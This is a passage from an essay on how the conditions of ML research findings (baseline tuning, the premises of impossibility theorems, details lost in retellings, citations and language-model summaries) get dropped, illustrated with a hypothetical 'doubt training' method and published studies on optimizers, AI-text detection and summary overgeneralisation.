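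Xu and colleagues do have an argument against DPO that doesn't depend on tuning. If the training data contains only a preference for answer A over answer B, a model can satisfy DPO's objective perfectly by never giving B, even if it nearly always gives a third answer, C, that isn't in the data. PPO's penalty for straying from the original model rules this out if that model would never have given C. The argument shows that DPO can fail this way, but not how often it does.

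### Gains that disappear when the baseline is tuned

A baseline can also be weak because nobody tuned it properly. Many researchers have claimed that their optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that several of these comparisons took AdamW's settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Improving the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

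They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals one setting at a time until no further change helped. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters even the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fair either, because the best weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

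The small remaining gains may be real. Wen's fitted curves predicted that Muon, one of the fastest rivals, would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion and still ahead at 8 billion, although the researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion runs by hand. To measure how much of a gain remains, *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) defines survival as the gap between two methods after tuning divided by the gap before tuning. If a new method leads by 0.010 before tuning and by 0.002 afterwards, its survival is 20%. For a new way of setting Muon's weight decay, the paper finds that most of the gain came from tuning, but that a small real advantage remains and grows with model size.

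Poor tuning doesn't explain every gain. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason, tried six learning rates on two of its baselines, and neither came close to the new method with any of them. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents improved on twenty published baselines, ten of which had used only fixed settings. When the agents could only tune, they recovered a small fraction of the gain.

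More tuning can also produce a false success. The standard error of a single score on the 500 medical questions is about 2 points. If the doubt-training team tried 50 settings that were all equally useless, the best would score about 4.6 points above the average by luck alone. The team should therefore choose its setting on one set of questions and report the score on another.

### When the need for tuning is itself a failure

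A method that needs 50 trials to beat its baseline has failed in practice if the people who would use it can't run that many. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every comparison that gave both the same amount of data. But with one setting picked at random, the expected shortfall from the best available result was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW, so a team that can do only one run takes a bigger risk with Muon. Muon's calculations also take longer, and when both optimizers had the same amount of time, AdamW led on the language models.

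The objection is much weaker if one group can do the search and everyone else can use the result. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts good settings for large models from smaller ones. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the loss from a full search. Mahadik's results suggest that DPO users can't share a search so easily, since they have to retune the method for each new model and dataset.

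Tuning also requires a way to recognise a good setting. Mahadik found that validation loss, a common signal that is easy to compute, poorly predicted how well DPO models did on the benchmarks people cared about. Alignment researchers face a harder version of this problem. The doubt-training team can compare settings because it has an answer key for its medical questions. But if the goal is to make a model truthful about matters that no person can check, nobody will know which of the 50 settings worked, and the need for tuning may well be a decisive objection to the method.

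Even then, the claim should be about how much tuning the method needs, and the baseline should get as many trials as the method. The team might write, "With ten trials each over learning rate and batch size, doubt training did not beat ordinary fine-tuning, and we think few users could run more trials." If another group later publishes settings that work without a search, readers will know the claim no longer applies.

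## Impossibility proofs and their assumptions

However many settings the doubt-training team tries, another might work. A theorem can rule out every method of a certain kind at once, regardless of how much tuning the researchers did or whether their code had a bug. But it proves impossibility only under its premises, just as an experiment supports a finding only under the conditions tested. Someone who drops a premise makes a claim that hasn't been proved and may well be false. People did this with a set of theorems about early neural networks and, more recently, with a theorem about detecting machine-written text.

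### What Minsky and Papert proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed it in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The perceptrons they studied classify grids of black and white pixels. Each unit in a single layer takes some of the pixels as input and outputs 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Minsky and Papert asked how many pixels the units need as input.

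One of their tasks was parity, or deciding whether the number of black pixels is odd. They proved that at least one unit has to take input from every pixel. Two pixels are enough to show the problem. Suppose each unit takes input from one pixel, the weights are a and b, and the threshold is t. The machine must output "no" when neither pixel is black, so t is at least 0. It must output "yes" when only one is black, so a and b are both greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both are black.

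For a grid of n pixels, the proof averages the weights over every rearrangement of the pixels. The averaged weights still compute parity, because parity doesn't depend on where the black pixels are. The weighted total is then a polynomial in the number of black pixels, and its degree is at most the largest number of pixels that any one unit sees. To get parity right, the total must cross the threshold n times as the number of black pixels goes from 0 to n, so the degree must be at least n.

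Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for connectedness, the task of deciding whether the black pixels form a single piece. As the grid grows, the number of pixels that at least one unit must take input from grows without limit.

These theorems hold for any weights and any training procedure, but only for a single layer of units. A network with more layers can find the parity of four pixels by finding the parity of each pair and then the parity of the two answers, with no unit taking more than two inputs. Minsky and Papert had no theorem against such networks. They expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile", but presented this as an intuitive judgment that researchers should try to confirm or reject. It was also unclear at the time how to train the lower layers. Back-propagation, a method for doing so, became widely known in the 1980s. Today's language models have many layers,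 which shows that the judgment was wrong but does not contradict the theorems.

### How the theorems became a verdict on neural networks

Other people took the proofs to mean that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers should abandon them. Papert (1988) later wrote that readers had drawn this conclusion from the book, though it had shown much less. He also admitted that a suggestion in the book had misled them.

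Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, doubts that the proofs ended neural network research by themselves, though the book is often blamed for it. He argues that the "official" interpretation of the proofs resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that built programs from explicit symbols and rules and had its own funding and authority. Neural network researchers interpreted the same proofs in several ways. He adds that the official history changed when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. His earlier study, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), traces the end of the dispute separately for Rosenblatt and for two other research groups.

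The simple story survives even among people who describe the theorems carefully. A university course chapter, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, explains that the theorems were correct and that the wider AI community read too much into them, but it still blames that reading for the near-complete abandonment of neural networks for over a decade. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) reports a common belief that the book, whose result concerned one layer of units, led to a decade and a half without any AI research. That belief can't be right if symbolic AI was flourishing at the time.

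### A limit on detecting machine-written text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any program can tell machine-written text from human writing. Such a detector gives each text a score, with higher scores for text more likely to be machine-written. The theorem limits the detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. The AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

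The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of texts, we can compare the probability that a human text belongs to it with the probability that a machine text does. TV is the largest difference that any set gives. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. The theorem is:

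AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The texts that a detector flags form a set, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second, and the formula gives the largest area that this limit allows. If TV is 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

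The theorem holds for any two sources of text, but it doesn't give the TV between them. To conclude that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also had to assume that more advanced models imitate human text more closely. They call this an assumption and give some evidence for it. Across four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, their estimate of TV fell as the model grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted all tokens (words and pieces of words) into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This discards most of the differences between texts, so the true TV could be much larger and might not follow the same trend.

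Sadasivan and colleagues also point out that TV can be high if the model's developer adds a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. They cite a watermark detector that caught 99.8% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human-written news articles, which requires a TV of at least 0.988 for those texts. A detector that works proves that TV is large. If a detector fails, TV may still be large, because a better detector might succeed.

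The survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) introduces the theorem as "a discovery of impossibility". It then explains that detection is hard when TV is small, but anyone who repeats only the label omits that premise.

### Why many samples change the limit

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge, such as the posts of a Twitter account that may belong to a bot. Suppose TV is 0.1 because a certain kind of post makes up 45% of what people write and 55% of what the bot writes. One post is very weak evidence. But among 1,000 independent posts, we would expect 450 of that kind from a person and 550 from the bot, and chance typically shifts the count by only about 16. A detector that flags every account with more than 500 such posts will rarely be wrong.

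If TV is δ for one sample, Chakraborty and colleagues show that for n independent samples it is at least:

1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2)

With δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 2exp(−5), or about 0.987. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the average error of the best possible detector as (1 − TV)/2 when both sources are equally likely.

| Independent samples | TV | Average error of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
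| 1 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 500 | at least 0.836 | at most 8.2% |
| 1,000 | at least 0.987 | at most 0.7% |
| 2,000 | at least 0.9999 | at most 0.005% |

This is consistent with the first theorem, which still holds if we treat all 1,000 posts as one long text. The TV is then 0.987, so the limit on the AUROC is above 0.999. As Schnell explains, the two results are about different amounts of evidence.

Chakraborty and colleagues also write that detection is "always possible" with enough samples, a claim that can be repeated without its conditions as easily as "impossible" can. Their first theorem requires the samples to be independent and to come from the same source. A thousand copies of one post provide no more evidence than one copy. The sentences of an essay share a topic, a writer and a line of argument, so 1,000 of them contain less evidence than 1,000 independent samples with the same δ. If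 a person and a bot share an account, its posts don't all come from the same source.

A second theorem in the same paper allows some dependence between samples, measured by a number ρ. At ρ = 0 the samples are independent, and at ρ = 1 the expected value of each sample is the average of the earlier ones in its group. However, the inequality behind this theorem applies only if the dependence is weak. For δ = 0.1 and groups of ten related sentences, ρ has to be below about 0.056, no matter how many groups there are.

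Sometimes there are no further samples. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), another survey, contrasts bots, which can supply many texts, with students who hand in one essay. A longer essay can't make the best detector worse, but Schnell notes that without further assumptions about how human and machine writing differ, its error need not approach zero as the text gets longer.

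### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Later work shows that detectors can have statistical guarantees even when each token depends on the ones before it. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) achieves this with a version of the central limit theorem for dependent sequences. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) also allows dependent tokens, but it tests whether one known model wrote the text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) covers a mixture of models. Assuming independence was therefore one way to prove that detection is possible, but detection does not require it.

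Editing is a more serious obstacle. According to *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), a longer text doesn't help detection if the writer is allowed enough edits to make machine text follow the same distribution as human text. Otherwise, the detection error shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, questions the assumption in both 2023 papers that there is one known distribution of human writing. A university that receives one essay doesn't know how that student normally writes. Suppose 10% of students write so much like an AI system that the TV between each student's writing and the AI's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' own essays, or at least 7.5% of all honest essays. If the university instead limits every student's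 risk of a false accusation to 1%, and the student closest to AI writing has a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

Garland says that these figures are illustrative and that nobody has measured the real ones. To argue that they are plausible, he cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers. But those detectors may just have been bad, and Garland himself warns that a classifier's failure doesn't prove that two kinds of text are close. Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues in which detectors built for one standardised exam separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native speakers.

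Newer commercial detectors do much better on text that is entirely human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays as "AI" if they were submitted before ChatGPT existed. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the same detectors flagged none of the unedited research abstracts from 2013–2015. After an AI system lightly edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 2023–2025, GPTZero flagged 38–49% of them and Pangram 64–80%. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written versions that had been run through a tool designed to disguise AI writing.

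These results suggest that TV is large between ordinary human writing and unedited AI text, so the 2023 limit does little to restrict detection there. Light editing violates a different premise, that each text comes from either a person or a machine. A university can't use the TV between the two sources, whatever its value, to decide how to classify a text that came from both.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

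A reader of such a theorem should list its premises and check whether the real case breaks any of them. If it breaks none, the reader has to accept the conclusion. The perceptron theorems cover only one layer, so they don't apply to a many-layered network. The low limit for a single post doesn't apply to someone who has a thousand independent posts. But Garland's result does apply to a university that has only one essay from each student and whose students' writing overlaps with AI text. Buying a better detector wouldn't get around the result, but asking for drafts or an oral defence could, because his theorems cover only detectors that judge a single text.

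A false premise undermines an impossibility proof only if the proof uses that premise. For example, GPT-2 is long out of date, which weakens the evidence that total variation distance (TV) falls as models improve, but the theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues does not depend on GPT-2.

An impossibility proof does not apply to a method that breaks one of the proof's premises, but that method may still fail. Many-layered networks were already outside the perceptron theorems in 1969, but they still lacked a practical training method. Checking premises is also useful only where there is a proof, and the claim that machine unlearning is impossible rests mainly on experiments.

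Suppose someone proves that a model which answers every question must sometimes be wrong about facts missing from its training data, and a critic concludes that doubt training can't work. The theorem doesn't apply, because doubt training is meant to produce a model that doesn't answer every question. Experiments are still needed to show whether the model learns to say "I don't know" to the right questions.

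## How conditions are lost when people retell a finding

Readers can check the conditions of an experiment or the premises of a proof in the original, but most people who hear of a result never do, because they have already learned about it from a colleague, a later paper or a news article. Experiments suggest that people retelling a result usually keep the main claim but leave out most of the information about how far to trust it.

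### An experiment on spoken forecasts

The closest experiment comes from economics. For *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) played recorded forecasts to 540 people, who then passed on what they had heard in voice messages. The speakers argued that house prices in an unnamed American city, or the revenue of an unnamed retailer, would rise or fall. Each forecast had a reliable and an unreliable version. Sometimes only the wording differed, with "definitely" in the reliable version and "possibly" in the unreliable one. Sometimes the unreliable speaker also stumbled, cited poor sources and admitted having no relevant expertise.

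The people retelling the forecasts had the best chance of winning $20 if their message changed listeners' beliefs by the same amount as the original did, so they had a reason to keep everything that mattered.

Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a retelling, and knew which it was. They estimated what the original speaker had predicted and how likely that prediction was to be roughly right. Those who heard the originals rated the reliable forecasts about 30 percentage points more likely to be roughly right than the unreliable ones. Retelling shrank that gap by about 90%, but it shrank the gap between their estimates of what had been predicted in forecasts of a rise and of a fall by only about 35%.

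Retelling made reliable forecasts less credible and unreliable ones more credible, by similar amounts. People who heard the originals changed their expectations about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while people who heard retellings changed theirs by about the same amount after either. If the same thing happens to failed experiments, a careful experiment and a careless one will count equally against a method.

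Speakers often left out the forecast's reliability even when they had time to mention it. Between 87% and 95% of the retellings mentioned the forecast's direction, but only 30% to 45% included any sign of its reliability. Retellings of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, were no better. Speakers used the extra words to repeat more of the arguments for the forecast.

### Why the speakers left it out

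Graeber and colleagues tested several explanations and found that reliability had not come to mind while the speakers were talking. The speakers did think it was important. When asked how much each kind of information would raise their chance of the bonus, they gave average answers of 71% for the forecast and 68% for its reliability. They also did not expect reliability to be harder to convey, since 62% of a separate group chose to be paid for conveying it rather than the forecast. They still remembered it afterwards, and could tell reliable originals from unreliable ones as well as people who had only just heard them.

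The researchers then changed what speakers heard, what they were paid for and what they saw on the screen.

| Version of the experiment | Forecast information lost | Reliability information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 35% | 90% |
| Forecast and confidence also given as numbers | 13% | 89% |
| Equal pay for conveying the forecast and its reliability | 40% | 65% |
| Equal pay, with reminders just before and during recording | 53% | 39% |

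*Lost in Transmission* (2024), an earlier version of the work, puts the loss of reliability information at "more than twice" the loss of forecast information, and the 2025 version puts it at about three times. Both versions report the same main experiment, in which the ratio is about 2.6. The ratio is lower when speakers are paid for conveying both kinds of information.

Stating confidence as a number did surprisingly little to keep information about reliability in the retellings. The original speakers said they were 90% or 10% confident, but only about a quarter of the retellings included the figure. Reminders worked much better. When the people retelling the forecast had to confirm that both the forecast and its reliability counted, and a message in large red type repeated this as they recorded, nearly 80% mentioned reliability. But they conveyed the forecast itself less well.

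Part of the reason may be that listeners rarely ask how certain a claim is or where it came from. The researchers had a language model label the questions in a collection of recorded British conversations. It found 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only second-hand, and only two of these asked about certainty or source. Statements about reliability may also be harder to recall because they resemble one another more than statements about the subject do. "I'm quite sure" could go with any forecast, while an argument about building permits belongs to a particular one.

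If that is right, some conditions of a failed experiment should disappear sooner than others. A phrase like "with three learning rates" could come from thousands of machine-learning papers, so people may forget it sooner than the fact that the doubt-training team used medical questions. This is only a guess, because nobody in these experiments retold a scientific result.

### When the setting disappears

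Reliability also differs from scope. The finding that doubt training failed on a one-billion-parameter model could be reliable and still provide no evidence about larger models. An older and much smaller experiment by Green and Clémence, in *Discovery of the faithfulness gene* (2008), comes closer to testing what happens to scope when people retell a finding.

Green and Clémence used a finding by biologists who had given mice a gene from the prairie vole, a species that forms lasting pairs. The mice became more sociable after a dose of the hormone vasopressin. Two days later, the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that a gene had made the mouse "faithful", and speculated about human relationships. Green and Clémence gave this article to 20 people, took it away, and had them describe it to 20 others who had not seen it. Everyone then wrote down what the article was about.

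| Word | Readers' spoken descriptions | Readers' written accounts | Listeners' written accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vole | 100% | 80% | 55% |
| Vasopressin | 45% | 35% | 0% |
| Gene | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Man or human | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The newspaper had used "vole" nine times and "man" or "human" twice. After one retelling, more accounts mentioned people than voles, and nearly half of the listeners' accounts left out the vole. The species is a condition of the finding, just as model size is. In a second study with 70 people, 43% of the listeners' accounts used the word "vole".

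These are counts of words, and someone who wrote "human" may have been pointing out that nobody had tested the gene in humans. Green and Clémence also object to treating such changes as damage. In their view, people rebuild a finding in terms they can use in conversation. That may explain why people leave out the vole, but a reader who wants to know what the biologists showed still needs to know that the finding was about voles.

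### Conditions lost in citations

Unlike the people in these experiments, researchers who cite a paper can keep it open while they write, have time to revise, and usually know the subject. They still lose conditions, sometimes with serious consequences.

In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a short letter about hospital patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, titled "Addiction rare in patients treated with narcotics". *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) recounts how later publications cited the letter as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe. By 2017 it had more than 600 citations, and fewer than 20% of the publications citing it acknowledged the original setting. Taking opioids at home for months is very different from taking them under the supervision of hospital staff. The citations created the impression that addiction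 was unlikely, which contributed to the opioid epidemic.

Chen and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Cobb and colleagues, who examined 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals. About 19% either left out crucial nuances or entirely misrepresented the earlier research. Because this figure combines both problems, the share that dropped a condition must be lower if any of the claims were wrong in some other way.

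Chen and colleagues automated the comparison to study citations on a much larger scale. They searched the full text of about 42 million papers for sentences that reported a finding from a single source, then collected the sentences in each cited paper that stated results or conclusions. A model trained on human ratings scored how closely the citing sentence matched each of these, from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Authors rarely indicate which sentence they mean, so Chen and colleagues kept the highest score for each citation. This gave about 13 million pairs of sentences, most of which scored around 3.5. Scores were higher when researchers cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field, or papers that were free to read.

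They also looked for a "telephone effect", named after the game in which children whisper a message from one to the next. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same year and field that cited the same claim in an original paper. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, another paper that had cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and lower still when the intermediary's own citation was a poor match.

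That is a tiny difference on a scale from 1 to 5. It may also have other causes, because authors who cite an intermediary could differ from those who don't in ways that matching by year and field cannot control for. Citing an intermediary is also only a rough sign of having relied on it. Some authors copy a claim from a review and cite only the original, and the comparison counts them as having gone straight to the source, which would make the measured effect too small.

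A more basic limitation is that the scores combine topic, wording and generality in one number, so they don't measure lost conditions separately. Chen and colleagues warn that a low score does not amount to a miscitation. A citation can also score high when a condition has been lost. Suppose the doubt-training team reports its result with all its conditions in one section, then writes "doubt training does not reduce falsehoods" in the conclusion. A later paper that repeats the conclusion word for word would get a nearly perfect score, because the team had already left the conditions out of its conclusion.

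Qualifiers often disappear like this, within a document or between a document and its summary. Graeber and colleagues mention the American intelligence estimate of 2002 on Iraqi weapons. A later review by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the executive summary had dropped several of the report's qualifiers, and that officials treated the conclusions as more definite the higher the draft went. Biomedical papers can do the same to one another. According to Chen and colleagues, Greenberg showed in 2009 how a hypothesis became an accepted fact through a chain of papers that cited it approvingly without direct evidence for it. (Counting each link in such a chain as separate evidence is a further mistake, which a later section discusses.)

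### News reports and tweets

Claims often become broader outside academic papers. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) paired 800 findings from scientific papers with reports of them in news articles and tweets. People with a degree in the relevant field or a related one judged which version was more general. In one pair, a finding about fathers and adolescents had become a claim about parents and "kids".

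| Source of the pairs | Report more general | Paper more general |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 42.5% | 28.5% |
| Tweets | 67.4% | 16.5% |
| Computer science findings (news and tweets together) | 42.9% | 30.4% |

Broadening was more common than narrowing everywhere, but more than a quarter of the news reports were narrower than the sentence in the paper, perhaps because a journalist had picked out one example. Of the four fields in the study, computer science is the closest to AI alignment. It had the smallest share of broadened findings and the largest share of findings that reports stated with more certainty than the paper did (43.5%).

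These percentages are rough because the judges often disagreed about which version was more general. Their agreement score was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wührl and colleagues also left out pairs in which the report was almost identical to the paper, so the share of all reports that broaden a finding is probably lower. But the difference between news and tweets is large, as one would expect if shorter formats leave less room for conditions.

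### How a generic statement widens a claim

"Doubt training doesn't work" is what linguists call a generic statement. It makes a claim about a whole category without indicating how many cases it covers. "Birds lay eggs" is another, which people accept although male birds and chicks don't lay any.

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, tested how people interpret generic statements about invented animals. When people read that "lorches have purple feathers", they took it to mean that nearly all lorches have them. But when they were told what share of lorches had purple feathers and asked whether the statement was true, many accepted it at 30%, or even at 10%. People therefore accept a generic statement when far fewer members of a group have the trait than they would infer from the statement alone.

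This allows a claim to grow without anybody lying or making an obvious mistake. Suppose a researcher knows of ten attempts at doubt training, three of which made the model worse. By the standard people applied to lorches, she can sincerely say that "doubt training makes models worse". Her listener concludes that it nearly always does. If he then tells someone that it "almost always" does, he is reporting what he understood, but the claim has grown from 30% to nearly 100% in two steps.

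Scientists and the public also read these sentences differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople judged generic statements about research, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", to be more generalisable and more credible than most scientists did. Two language models rated them higher still. An expert who writes "doubt training doesn't work" may expect colleagues to supply the missing conditions, but a newcomer can't supply them and may not realise that there are any.

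The results about lorches may not apply to methods. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* that the evidence for the asymmetry came from new animal categories, and that little was known about whether it held more widely. Negation may also matter. Most mosquitoes don't carry malaria, but "mosquitoes don't carry malaria" sounds false because people know that some do. If negative generics generally work this way, people should quickly reject "doubt training doesn't work" once they hear of a single success.

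Requiring every known attempt to have failed before saying that a method does not work would protect a method with a known success, but not a new one. If only one team has tried doubt training and it failed, then every known attempt has failed, and the claim that doubt training does not work seems true even to somebody with strict standards.

### Whether failures lose their conditions in the same way

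None of the studies above compares what happens to positive and negative findings. Graeber's forecasts of a fall are not negative results, because they predict a change, just as forecasts of a rise do. Chen and colleagues do not separate citations of successes from citations of failures. Wührl's judges labeled findings that explicitly reported no relationship between two things, but the study breaks down its figures on generality only by outlet and field.

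The opioid letter is probably the closest parallel. It reported that addiction was rare under conditions that most later publications left out, and readers took it to mean that addiction is rare in general. "We saw little addiction in hospital" became "there is little risk of addiction", much as "we saw no benefit in a small model" becomes "there is no benefit". It is only one case, though, and people remember it because the consequences were so bad.

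The same losses seem likely when people describe failed methods. If speakers omit reliability because nobody asks about it and it doesn't come to mind, they should omit it whether the result was good or bad. Few people who hear that doubt training failed will ask how many learning rates the team tried.

Supporters of a method, however, have a strong motive to remember the conditions under which it failed. They will point out, for example, that the team used only a small model. As a result, people might keep mentioning the conditions of a negative result for longer than those of a positive one, at least while the method has supporters.

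What people do after hearing the retold finding probably matters more. Someone who hears that a method works may try it, which requires knowing the model, settings and code the original team used. They either go back to the paper or discover the conditions when the method fails for them. Someone who hears that a method doesn't work has no reason to do either. So even if positive and negative results lose their conditions at the same rate, people are more likely to recover the conditions of the positive ones. The doubt-training team's three learning rates could stay forgotten for years because everyone who might have looked them up had decided to work on something else.

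## How language models widen findings when they summarise them

Many people now learn about a paper by asking a language model to summarise it. Unlike the people who retold forecasts from memory, a model can have the whole paper in its prompt and could repeat every condition. Its summaries still often leave conditions out, though how often depends heavily on the model and the request.

### How to tell that a summary is too broad

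Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They began with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Newer models have since superseded all ten. They collected 4,900 summaries, of which 4,300 were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 were of full medical articles.

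Two experts then coded the conclusions of every original and every summary. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it was a generic statement, gave a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it had a generalised conclusion and the original did not. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, coded 100 texts in the same way. Agreement scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

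In one of their examples, an abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats per day than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which presents the result of one trial as a general fact about coffee.

This made-up example, which is not taken from any model's output, shows how much further the widening can go. Suppose a language model gives false answers to 30% of the questions in three question sets. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers this to 19% and doubt training to 20%.

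| Constructed text | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | On these three question sets, doubt training did not beat the baseline, ordinary fine-tuning. | |
| Summary | Doubt training does not beat ordinary fine-tuning. | The question sets are gone and the tense is now present. |
| Summary of the summary | Doubt training is ineffective. | The baseline is gone. |
| Advice | Researchers should not use doubt training. | The finding is now a recommendation. |

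"Doubt training is ineffective" is false, because doubt training removed a third of the false answers. But if a model had received only the second sentence and written the third sentence, Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would not have counted this as overgeneralisation, because both sentences are generic and in the present tense. Their method can therefore miss cases where a summary drops the baseline, which matters a great deal for negative results.

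Peters and Chin-Yee's definition of overgeneralisation can also flag harmless changes. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls their study careful but stresses that the definition is very specific, and advises readers to treat the conclusions with caution. A present-tense claim may be justified if the evidence is strong. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this and did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted. They argue that a reader who asks only for a summary should still get one no broader than the original.

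### How often the older models did it

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many more of the 100 summaries had them, for each of three ways of asking for a summary.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
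| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The study's best-known figure, that models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, covers only the first three rows, so anyone who repeats it as a figure for language models in general is dropping a condition. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 added 21 generalised conclusions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 20, while Claude 2 had one fewer than the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had 40 generalised conclusions, compared with 20 in the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .064). With 100 abstracts, the test could easily miss a real difference.

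Most models were more likely to generalise a conclusion when asked to be accurate. The instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made the models more likely to produce them, but they did not test this.

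The human summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarise articles for other experts. It had covered all 100 of the full articles, and its summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those from Journal Watch. Because this is a ratio of odds, the percentages would differ by a smaller factor. If 20% of the human summaries had been generalised, about 55% of the models' summaries would have been. Journal Watch is a demanding comparison, and a university press office might generalise much more often.

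### Certainty and scope

A summary can widen a finding's scope without making it sound more certain. Dropping "in small models" from "Doubt training may not reduce false answers in small models" extends the claim to every model but leaves it just as tentative. If only "may" is dropped, the claim becomes more certain but still covers only small models. Wührl and colleagues therefore rated certainty and generality separately. The two overlap a little, because phrases like "mainly observed for", which they count as expressions of uncertainty, also limit where a finding applies.

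Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured only changes in certainty. They asked five models to paraphrase each of 397 sentences reporting a scientific finding, and had another model, gpt-5.4-mini, judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the certainty, depending on the model. When the models rewrote the findings as news, the range was 44.3% to 75.3%.

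Across the two tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often, though Llama lowered it more often than it raised it when rewriting sentences from radiology reports.

The percentages are rough because people disagree a lot about how certain a sentence sounds. The 129 people who checked a sample of the judgments had an agreement score of only about 0.25. The judging model matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable substitute for a person.

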